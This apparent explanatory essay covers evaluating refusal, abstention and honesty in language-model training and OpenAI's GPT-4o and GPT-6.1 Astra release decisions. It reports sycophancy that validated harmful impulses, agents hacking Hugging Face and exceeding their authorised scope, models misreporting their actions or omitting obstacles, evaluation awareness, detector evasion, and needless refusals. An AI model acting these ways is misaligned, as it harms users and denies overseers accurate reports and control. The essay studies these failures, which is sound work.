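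After DPO on these pairs and a set of general ones, the open model Ministral-8B ranked 91.7% of 156 held-out legal pairs correctly, up from 56.4%. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone reached 58.3%. Franzone and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the test, because DPO optimises "the same quantity scored at evaluation". The test measures length-corrected ranking accuracy, counting a pair as correct if the chosen response has the higher average log-probability per token. DPO's margin also includes the reference model's log-probabilities, but those stay fixed, so raising the margin also raises the difference being tested.

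This is a sensible test for a reward model. A reward model receives finished responses and has to score the better one higher, so it uses teacher forcing in practice, for example when choosing the best of several drafts by another model.

However, a model abstains only if it writes a refusal, and Manacá-1B never wrote one even though refusals became thousands of times more likely. The 91.7% therefore doesn't measure how often Ministral-8B would decline a legal question, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what the trained models write.

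The result is also weak evidence about needless refusals, because of how the researchers corrected for length. The original refusals averaged about 11 tokens, while the answers they were paired with averaged about 100. To keep length from revealing which response was preferred, they had an untrained copy of Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses. It wrote longer refusals for unanswerable questions, but for answerable ones it replaced the needless refusal with a confident answer that ignored the passages. Needless refusals had appeared in 91 of the 156 test pairs, so after the rewriting most of the test no longer checked whether the model would reject one.

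The same model rewrote the training and test pairs with the same instructions, so DPO may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. On a larger set of 280 rewritten pairs, training on the original legal pairs raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 22.5 after training on rewritten ones. Franzone and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to length differences in the original pairs, which is also plausible. Testing the trained model on refusals and answers that a different model rewrote would help separate the two explanations.

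Their results on ContextualJudgeBench, a general benchmark that also supplied training pairs, are more reassuring. When the passages didn't contain the answer, the share of pairs in which Ministral-8B preferred the refusal rose from 30% to 78%. When the passages did contain it, the share in which the model preferred the answer rose from 74% to 93%. Each figure is based on only roughly 50 pairs, but the model seems to have become better at judging both kinds of question, with no sign of the trade-off seen in the 125-million-parameter model.

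### Evidence from reasoning and reinforcement learning

Training without preference pairs can also change how often a model declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack necessary details. To create questions of the last type, for example, the researchers took school mathematics problems and deleted everything before the final question.

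AbstentionBench found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. The result concerns reasoning training, not DPO or KTO, and the average covers only two pairs of models: a Llama 70B model and a Qwen 32B model, each with and without reasoning training. Letting the reasoning models think for longer generally improved accuracy on answerable problems but made abstention worse.

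The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising that a problem is unsolvable but fail to decline it. The failure to abstain may therefore occur after a model has detected a reason for doubt.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, which has an openly released model from each stage of training. Compared with the base model, post-training as a whole improved abstention except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, follows DPO and reduced abstention, so testing only after DPO would have missed the drop.

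AbstentionBench mainly reports recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. It also measures precision, the share of refusals that were justified, which was generally high. But precision depends on the mix of questions. The 125-million-parameter model would have a precision of 70% if half the questions were unanswerable and 95% if nine tenths were, though it would needlessly decline 26.3% of answerable questions in both cases. The rate of needless refusals is therefore easier to compare between tests. A language model labelled the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in abstention may not be real.

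Reinforcement learning can also use the penalty rule directly. Mohamadi, Wang and Li, whose penalty prompts had little effect, trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and $-L$ for a wrong one. They did not use DPO or KTO. With a penalty of 10, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only above 91% confidence. At that penalty, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell to 10% by step 300. On hard puzzles, it stayed above 95% throughout.

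At step 80, the model seemed to have learned to decline everything, but by step 300 it was declining mostly the puzzles that were hard for it. A developer who tracked only the hard puzzles would have seen almost no difference between the two checkpoints, and one who stopped at step 80 would have discarded a run that later recovered. Not every run recovers, though. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle.

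In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) suggest a mechanism that could explain both outcomes. They studied reinforcement learning that rewards one kind of response without checking it, including "I don't know" in response to school mathematics problems. If the reward is $b$ for declining and $r$ for a correct answer, and the model is right with probability $p$, early training tends to favour answering when $pr > b$ and declining when $pr < b$. When it favours declining, the model may stop answering altogether unless its accuracy improves quickly enough. With a penalty of 10 or 20, a model must be very accurate before answering is worth more than declining. The puzzle-solving model may therefore have started by declining nearly everything, and become accurate enough to recover only under the smaller penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test those puzzles, so this explanation is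 a guess.

Mohamadi and colleagues found a more gradual trade-off on competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Training with a penalty of 1 lowered the share of correct answers by about one percentage point and the share of wrong answers by more than five. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered correct answers by roughly a further 25 points and wrong answers by another 3.5. Under the scoring rule, the higher penalty is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

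## Two OpenAI release decisions: the GPT-4o update of 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

OpenAI has publicly explained two decisions about whether to release a model it had tested. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in tests of whether a model does what people intend.

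OpenAI has not published the training metrics for either model. It trained the GPT-4o update with reinforcement learning, not DPO or KTO, so the episode is not direct evidence about reward margins. But it shows that a model could please its raters, pass a release process and still behave worse.

### How the GPT-4o update reached users

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and gives one main cause, too much weight on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the training and the release decision in more detail. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first account "relatively thin" and later compared the second to a good postmortem of a system outage.

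OpenAI combines several reward signals in its reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

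Made-up numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the primary signal and two new signals all score a candid answer at 0.7, but the primary signal scores a flattering answer at 0.6 and each new signal scores it at 0.9. With one new signal at 20% of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, still below the candid answer's 0.7. With both new signals at 20% each, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72 and ranks first. A developer who tested each signal separately would have found nothing wrong. The accounts don't give the real weights, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

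KTO can also use thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained with it might learn the same preference for agreement, but this episode did not test that.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, using test sets it calls offline evaluations. It also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new model and looking at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. However, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release checks tested for it.

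OpenAI chose to launch the update despite the testers' doubts, after users had responded well to it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

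OpenAI says the model not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry, and it wrote lines celebrating hunger.

### What each signal measured

The evidence available before the launch came from several kinds of measurement:

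| Signal | Kind | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings and other reward signals | Training proxy | Not public |
| Offline evaluations | Behavioural evaluation | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Behavioural evaluation that could block a launch | Presumably passed, because A/B tests come after them |
| A/B tests | Behavioural evaluation scored by users | Users seemed to like the model |
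| Expert spot checks | Human judgement | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | None | None |

The A/B tests evaluated behaviour, since users responded to what the model wrote for them. But the metrics included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to get. Even if nobody in the test had contributed to the training data, a high score would only show that new users also approved of the model's responses, not whether they approved for good reasons. Training and testing overlapped in a similar way for Franzone and colleagues' legal reward models, because DPO optimised the quantity that their test measured.

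Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look preferable, instead of improving their responses. If raters tend to prefer agreement, that preference affects both the training signal and the test. Side-by-side preferences and usage patterns don't remove the problem, because they also depend on what users like.

The testers' judgement was the only warning from outside these metrics, but this case does not show that intuition is generally the better guide. There is no set threshold for "slightly off", and OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often had, blocking every launch that raised such doubts would have stopped many good updates.

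### The defence of tests on users

There is still a good case for A/B tests as the measure closest to actual use. Users judge the answers to prompts they wrote themselves, and developers don't have to guess in advance which behaviour might go wrong. Most of the DPO experiments described earlier used a language model in place of such users.

OpenAI discovered its mistake partly through feedback from users after the launch, which supports this defence. It still argues that real use helps reveal subtle changes that its evaluations miss. On this view, the small test was at fault because it reduced users' experience to a few aggregate numbers.

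Small tests are also bad at finding rare harms. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in 10,000 had a dangerous exchange each week, a week-long test on 5,000 people would have a 61% chance of including no such exchange. A full release would produce about 50,000 a week. The size of OpenAI's test is not public. Even if it included one dangerous exchange, the average rating would hardly change.

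But the April model was noticeably more sycophantic in general, and a larger test would not have helped if people approved of the sycophancy. Someone who asks for encouragement to make an impulsive decision may give the encouragement a thumbs-up and regret the decision a week later. In its first account, OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret a decision, but a user can remain satisfied with a false answer until they learn it is false.

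So A/B tests are probably best at finding problems that users notice and dislike, and they are a poor test of behaviour that users enjoy or can't see.

### What OpenAI changed

Before the episode, the OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. Afterwards, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the measurements were imperfect and the A/B tests looked good.

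OpenAI also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It planned an optional "alpha" phase to let interested users try some models before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle. It said it would explain the known limitations of future updates when it released them.

The sycophancy tests fill the gap in testing for sycophancy, but the new rule on blocking launches matters more for problems that nobody has written a test for. Under that rule, the testers' impressions could have stopped the April update. The rule sets no threshold for how much doubt is enough to block a launch, so the decision would still have depended on whoever weighed those impressions against the numbers.

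### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was to follow GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which OpenAI had presented as its most aligned model. One of the tests behind that claim grew out of an incident that summer, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

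On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' report that day, published by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributes every detail to the Journal and says OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment. OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

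OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Journal's article, republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, reports from an interview with Jain that the model had regressed in both areas compared with its predecessor. She said that it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and that it would push ahead without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even if that might be unsafe.

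The Journal also reports that the model was planned to debut in October and was better at writing and completing difficult tasks without help, but it quotes no statement from Jain or OpenAI for these details. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for more reinforcement learning. This is less certain and does not appear in the Journal's article.

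These reports give no test scores or release thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not identify the tests in which the model did worse. The predecessor's card lists several candidates, including tests of whether a model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about coding work and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. OpenAI may have reused these tests, but that is a guess.

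It is also not known what in the training caused the regressions. The decision is therefore evidence that a behavioural evaluation can stop a release, but it can't show whether the training metrics looked good while behaviour got worse.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets difficult. An agent that stopped at every obstacle would never exceed its instructions, but it would finish very little. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so a developer who measured only completed tasks might have preferred it, much as the most over-cautious version of Manacá-1B looked best when tested only on harmful requests.

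This trade-off explains the scope problem better than it explains the deception. A persistent agent has to keep working when it meets an obstacle, but it can do that without misreporting what it did. Training may have rewarded the appearance of a finished task, which would encourage both persistence and false reports, but no public evidence confirms this.

### The two decisions as gates

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
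|---|---|---|
| Problem | Flattery and excessive agreement | Exceeding its scope and misreporting its actions |
| Release test for that problem | None | Alignment tests, not identified |
| Evidence for release | Offline evaluations and A/B tests | Less "laziness", better writing and more capability on difficult tasks |
| Evidence against | Some testers' impressions | Regressions in two areas |
| Decision | Released, then withdrawn | Not released |

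OpenAI made both decisions itself. In its accounts of the GPT-4o update, it doesn't say who made the final choice, though the testers clearly could not block the launch alone. Jain publicly explained the 2026 decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is unclear whether her team could have stopped the release if other executives had wanted to go ahead.

The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, both evaluated GPT-6 Astra before the system card came out, but their inclusion in the card doesn't show that either could have blocked the release. According to Asianet Newsable, Florida's attorney general has filed a motion to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification.

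OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits its 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But the decision also came after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, when a release that went wrong would have been especially damaging. A single decision isn't enough evidence to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of that pressure.

The second decision is also harder to check. The GPT-4o update reached millions of people, and the mistake became clear within days. If OpenAI's tests made GPT-6.1 Astra look worse than it is, users will never be able to discover that by using the model.

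An A/B test would probably have been a weak check on GPT-6.1 Astra, because a user who receives a finished task may rate it highly without knowing that the agent used a tool without permission or left a step out of its report. Finding such failures requires comparing the agent's report with a record of its actions.

Tests that do this can still miss failures in unfamiliar tasks. They can also miss failures when the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. A pass is therefore less informative than a failure. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short anyway, so any evaluation awareness it had did not completely hide these problems.

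### The release of GPT-6.2

According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, OpenAI upgraded the cheaper Sol model to version 6.1 at its developer conference, which opened the day after the Astra decision. It then released GPT-6.2 versions of both Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has a section on "blocker deception", apparently a test of whether a model is honest about obstacles it met.

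According to OpenAI's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Because of this, thezvi doubts that similar scores mean similar behaviour and expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

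OpenAI thus released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had regressed in how it reported its work, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra partly for the same general reason. The two decisions may be consistent, since the later regression could have been smaller and GPT-6.2 Astra may not have shared its forerunner's problems with scope. Leaving out an obstacle could also count as less serious than making a false claim about an action, and MASK likewise does not treat omissions as lies. But OpenAI evidently accepts some regressions from one model to the next, and without knowing its release threshold or GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell how much better GPT-6.2 Astra had to be.

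## Choosing the evaluation that decides whether a model is accepted

A gate is an evaluation with a stated threshold that a model must meet before the developer selects or releases it. OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds it used for GPT-4o or GPT-6.1 Astra, but some developers of small open models publish theirs, along with accounts of what went wrong.

*Vinci-Prova-7B-1.0*, the card for a 7-billion-parameter model from the Toronto company simpledirect, gives an especially detailed account of testing whether a recipe from an earlier model would also stop a different model from inventing facts. The developers started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an open model that its maker had already retired, applied supervised fine-tuning, and then trained it with DPO on 983 preference pairs at a beta of 0.05. Their main test has 93 prompts that invite the model to make up a specific detail, such as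 a legal citation. The original model did so on 53.8% of them and the trained model on 8.6%.

### Matching the test to the claim

The acceptance test should use answers that the model writes itself, with the model set up as people will use it. The system prompt, chat format, decoding settings and tools should all match deployment, since Tang's agent did worse when its training prompt differed from its deployment prompt, and Manacá-1B went off topic in an unfamiliar chat format. The model file should match too, because compression can change behaviour, and simpledirect warns that nobody has tested the compressed versions it publishes of its model.

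The developer also has to measure the behaviour they intend to claim, together with the error that training might cause in the opposite direction:

| Claim | What to count in the model's own answers | Opposite error |
|---|---|---|
| More honest | Statements under pressure that contradict the model's belief | Evasive answers, lost accuracy |
| Better at admitting ignorance | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
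| Better calibrated | Gap between accuracy and a named measure of confidence | Lost accuracy, confidence that no longer separates right from wrong |
| Safer | Harmful requests refused | Acceptable requests refused |

The Vinci results show how easy it is to claim more than was measured. A model might invent fewer facts because it knows more, or only because it makes fewer specific claims. On a second set of 93 prompts, models trained at a beta of 0.05 made 17.2 specific claims on average, while those trained at 0.1 made 22.0. The developers found no evidence that the remaining claims were more often right. They conclude that training made the model more reticent, which is a narrower claim than saying it became more accurate or more honest in MASK's sense.

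Their check for needless refusals was much weaker, with only 11 ordinary questions. The model declined none of them, but the developers report in the model card that it sometimes refuses simple tasks such as filling in a blank. A separate safety test did affect the choice of model. Fabrication kept falling as the developers lowered beta, but the model failed that test at 0.0125, so they released the 0.05 version. If they had counted only fabrications, they would have chosen the version that failed the safety test.

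### Keeping the scorer separate from training

If the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the acceptance test, a model can pass by learning that judge's preferences. OpenAI's A/B tests in 2025 had this weakness because user approval was also part of the training reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports that training against a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. The acceptance test therefore needs a scorer that was not used in training, preferably one from a different model family.

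An independent scorer can still be a bad one. simpledirect's cheapest gate was a program that searched each answer for hedging or refusal phrases, counted the answer as safe if it found one, and otherwise counted it as a fabrication. However, the trained models often hedged and then fabricated anyway. A model might say that it couldn't recall the exact figure and then name a section of a law that doesn't contain it. The program missed these answers, while a second scorer, GPT-4o with web search, could catch them:

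| | Fabrication rate, phrase search | Fabrication rate, GPT-4o with search |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, beta 0.05 | 10% | 8.6% |
| Earlier model, beta 0.1 | 3% | 19.4% |

The phrase search rated the earlier model better than the later one, though the earlier model fabricated more than twice as often. Both scored far below the gate's limit of 40%, and changing the limit would not have helped because the search put them in the wrong order. Across 42 models, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.105 with GPT-4o's, which is indistinguishable from zero. It did detect the large difference between the original Mistral model, at 75%, and the released one. The developers now use it for quick checks but never by itself to choose between trained checkpoints.

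### How many questions a gate needs

Manacá-1B's three versions refused 16, 14 and 15 of 16 harmful requests, but these results can't separate them, because each is compatible with a wide range of true refusal rates. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

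where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When the observed share is zero, the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, so zero of 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.84/19.84, or 19%. Larger tests narrow the range, though slowly:

| Result | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0% | 0% to 19% |
| 15 of 16 | 94% | 72% to 99% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 94 of 100 | 94% | 88% to 97% |
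| 0 of 400 | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| 375 of 400 | 94% | 91% to 96% |

An exact calculation gives slightly wider ranges for the small tests, up to 21% for zero of 16 and from 70% to 99.8% for 15 of 16. The usual textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives zero of 16 no uncertainty and puts the upper limit for 15 of 16 at an impossible 106%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that methods based on the theorem usually understate the uncertainty badly when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

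The same arithmetic sets a minimum size for an acceptance test. A test of 16 requests can't show that a model refuses at least 90% of harmful requests, because even a perfect score leaves a true rate of 81% possible. The test would need at least 35 requests, all refused, for the lower limit to reach 90%. To show that a harmful behaviour occurs in less than 1% of answers, a developer would need 381 answers with no cases of it. A test for wrongly refusing ordinary questions must also be large enough. When simpledirect refused none of 11 ordinary questions, its true refusal rate could still have been as high as 26%.

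These figures hold only if each question provides independent evidence. A hundred prompts made from ten templates provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated prompts, because a model that fails one version of a template will probably fail the others.

### The best of many checkpoints looks better than it is

Suppose a developer has 16 checkpoints that are equally good, each giving an acceptable answer to 80% of prompts, and tests each one on its own set of 100 prompts. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage points, so some checkpoints will score above 80% by luck. If the developer keeps the best of $M$ checkpoints, its expected score is about

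$$p + \kappa_M\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 draws it is 1.77, so the expected top score is 80 + 1.77 × 4, or about 87%. A developer with a threshold of 85% would usually find a checkpoint that passed, even though none of them is that good.

This calculation treats the errors as roughly normal. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives an upper limit on the inflation for independent errors with any distribution. When the standard errors all equal $\sigma$, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{(M-1)/2}$, or 11 points in this example.

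Developers can reduce the inflation by giving every checkpoint the same questions. An unusually easy set then raises all the scores, so it doesn't favour any one checkpoint. If the errors of the 16 scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected top score falls from 87% to about 83.5%. Viakhirev and colleagues measured this with eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter model and 64 exam questions. The winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 18.9 points when each configuration got its own eight questions, and by 3.1 points when all eight configurations answered all 64. Some of the improvement comes from each configuration answering eight times as many questions.

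Real checkpoints usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for separating the two parts. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates and $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The best candidate's expected lead over the average is then

$$\sigma\kappa_M = \underbrace{h^2\sigma\kappa_M}_{\text{real}} + \underbrace{(1-h^2)\,\sigma\kappa_M}_{\text{luck}}.$$

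If true quality and measurement error both have a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates leads the average by about 10 points on the original questions and about 5 on new ones. Selection is still worthwhile, but the winner's original score overstates its quality.

A developer with only one candidate can run into the same bias by looking at its score only when it passes. Suppose a training change makes a model 4 points worse, and the comparison with the old model has a standard error of 4 points. The new model will appear better 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear about 2 points better on average.

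Selection bias could plausibly account for the whole gain in Tang's customer-service agent, since Tang chose among 16 configurations on the same tasks that measured the gain. A score near 0.35 on 375 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The true correlation between the configurations' scores isn't known, but if it were 0.75, the best of 16 equally good configurations would score on average 2.2 points above its true level. The reported gain from DPO was 1.7 points.

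Experiments with real checkpoints find effects smaller than the 7 points in the example, but these effects can still be as large as the gains developers report. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 supervised training runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. For each run, they picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the test questions and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to select it and 0.05 points better on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) varied the number of candidates and found that selection inflated the winner's score by 1.5 points with three candidates and 4.0 with fifty. Scoring the winner on separate questions kept the bias within 0.4 points.

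Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this inflation, because it comes from chance, not leaked answers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, compared 173 models and estimated the inflation on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of 500 software engineering tasks. The two leading models each scored 79.2%, about 0.9 points too high by the paper's estimate. In 2025, the median increase when a new model took the lead was only 0.8 points.

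### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, a developer can ignore those on which both succeed or both fail, and look only at the ones where they differ. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the old model got right and $c$ the number that only the new one got right. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

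$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} \qquad (b \neq c).$$

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 87. If the new model fixed seven answers and broke none, $p$ is 0.016, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it fixed 17 and broke 10, $p$ is 0.25. The totals are the same in both cases, so developers should save each model's result on every question to tell them apart.

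simpledirect did this for fabrication. Supervised training fixed 20 of the original model's 93 answers and broke 5, and DPO then fixed 29 and broke 2. Comparing the original model directly with the released one gives 42 fixed and none broken, which is practically impossible by chance. Since the developers had used these prompts repeatedly while they worked on the recipe, the test rules out luck with individual answers but not a recipe that suits these particular prompts.

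Paired tests on large sets can also reveal small losses. Some weeks after the release, simpledirect compared the model with the original Mistral on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The trained model scored lower on all six, by 0.6 to 4.8 points, and five of the losses remained significant after correction for the six comparisons. On HellaSwag, for example, which has 10,042 questions, the trained model got 424 wrong that the original had answered correctly and 156 right that the original had missed, a net loss of 2.7 points. None of the four gates the developers reported at release covered these abilities.

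Comparing two training methods requires several runs of each, because the same method can produce quite different checkpoints. When simpledirect repeated its beta-0.1 training 23 times with different random seeds, scores on a 30-question honesty test ranged from 83% to 97%. A paired test of two checkpoints therefore doesn't show that one method is better than the other, but testing one checkpoint is enough to decide whether to release it.

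### A sealed test and a threshold fixed in advance

To decide whether to accept a model, developers need a test they haven't used to compare checkpoints or adjust the training recipe. They should keep it sealed until they have chosen a single candidate and written down what counts as a pass.

simpledirect wrote such a test for fabrication after it had frozen the recipe and chosen the checkpoint. The new set had 93 prompts on different subjects and legal jurisdictions, and 11 ordinary questions:

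| | Development prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral model | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| After DPO, beta 0.1 | 19.4% | 15.1% |
| After DPO, beta 0.05 (released) | 8.6% | 7.5% |

The main result held up. The new prompts were somewhat easier for the original model, but the released model still fabricated far less often than the original. The developers later scored 32 checkpoints on the new prompts, and the released one ranked ninth. The best had a fabrication rate of 4.3%. They did not switch to it, which would have turned the held-out set into another selection set.

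On the development prompts, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.05 seemed to reduce fabrication by 7.5 points. On the held-out prompts, with 17 pairs of training runs, the reduction was only 3.0 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.9). The developers present this and the misleading phrase search as the project's two measurement failures. An easier test could account for some of the shrinkage, but they found that the ratio between the fabrication rates at the two beta values had also changed, so a uniform difference in difficulty can't explain all of it.

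simpledirect then tested the recipe more strictly by applying it unchanged to three newer models, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. It used five pairs of runs for each model and two judges, and fixed in advance how much accuracy and willingness to answer the models could lose. Unsupported claims became less common in all three models. But all three lost too much accuracy on questions they could answer from supplied material, and by one judge's scores they also answered too few questions. simpledirect therefore recommended no checkpoint for release. If it had set the limits after seeing the results, it would have been tempted to loosen them because unsupported claims had dropped.

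The threshold should depend on how serious each kind of error is. For example, if the acceptance test measures abstention, the threshold should reflect the penalty for a wrong answer. The acceptance rule should also specify whether the observed score or the lower end of its confidence interval must meet the threshold. If a model gives 94 acceptable answers out of 100, its score meets a 90% threshold, but the lower end of its confidence interval does not.

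A developer can't keep reusing a sealed test, because each attempt is another chance for an unacceptable model to pass. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unacceptable model 5% of the time. If a developer submits ten unacceptable candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. After a failure, the developer needs new questions or a stricter threshold, and should report the number of attempts.

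### The most honest checkpoint that keeps its other abilities

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) selects the checkpoint with the highest honesty score on 100 MASK prompts among those that keep at least 95% of the original model's utility. Utility is the average accuracy on 285 general-knowledge questions, 100 school mathematics problems and 100 instruction-following tests.

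The rule evaluates the model's freely generated answers and sets a minimum for utility. A high honesty score can't compensate for utility below that minimum, as it could if the rule added the two scores. The minimum is also easy to apply to any training method.

Because utility is an average, though, a checkpoint can lose a lot of one ability and still qualify. If the original model scores 80% on all three tests, the average is allowed to fall to 76%, so the mathematics score could drop to 68% with the other two unchanged. A separate limit for each test would prevent this. But a score near 80% on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, so the limits would have to allow for chance or the tests would have to be larger.

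The honesty score is also uncertain, with a standard error of 4.6 points for a score of 70% on 100 prompts. Because the rule selects the highest of many such scores, the selected candidate's score is probably too high. The rule is reasonable for picking a candidate, but a developer should measure that candidate's honesty again on MASK prompts not used to choose it. As with any MASK score, the developer should also report the share of evasive answers, since the three utility tests wouldn't reveal evasion under pressure.

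### When two evaluations disagree

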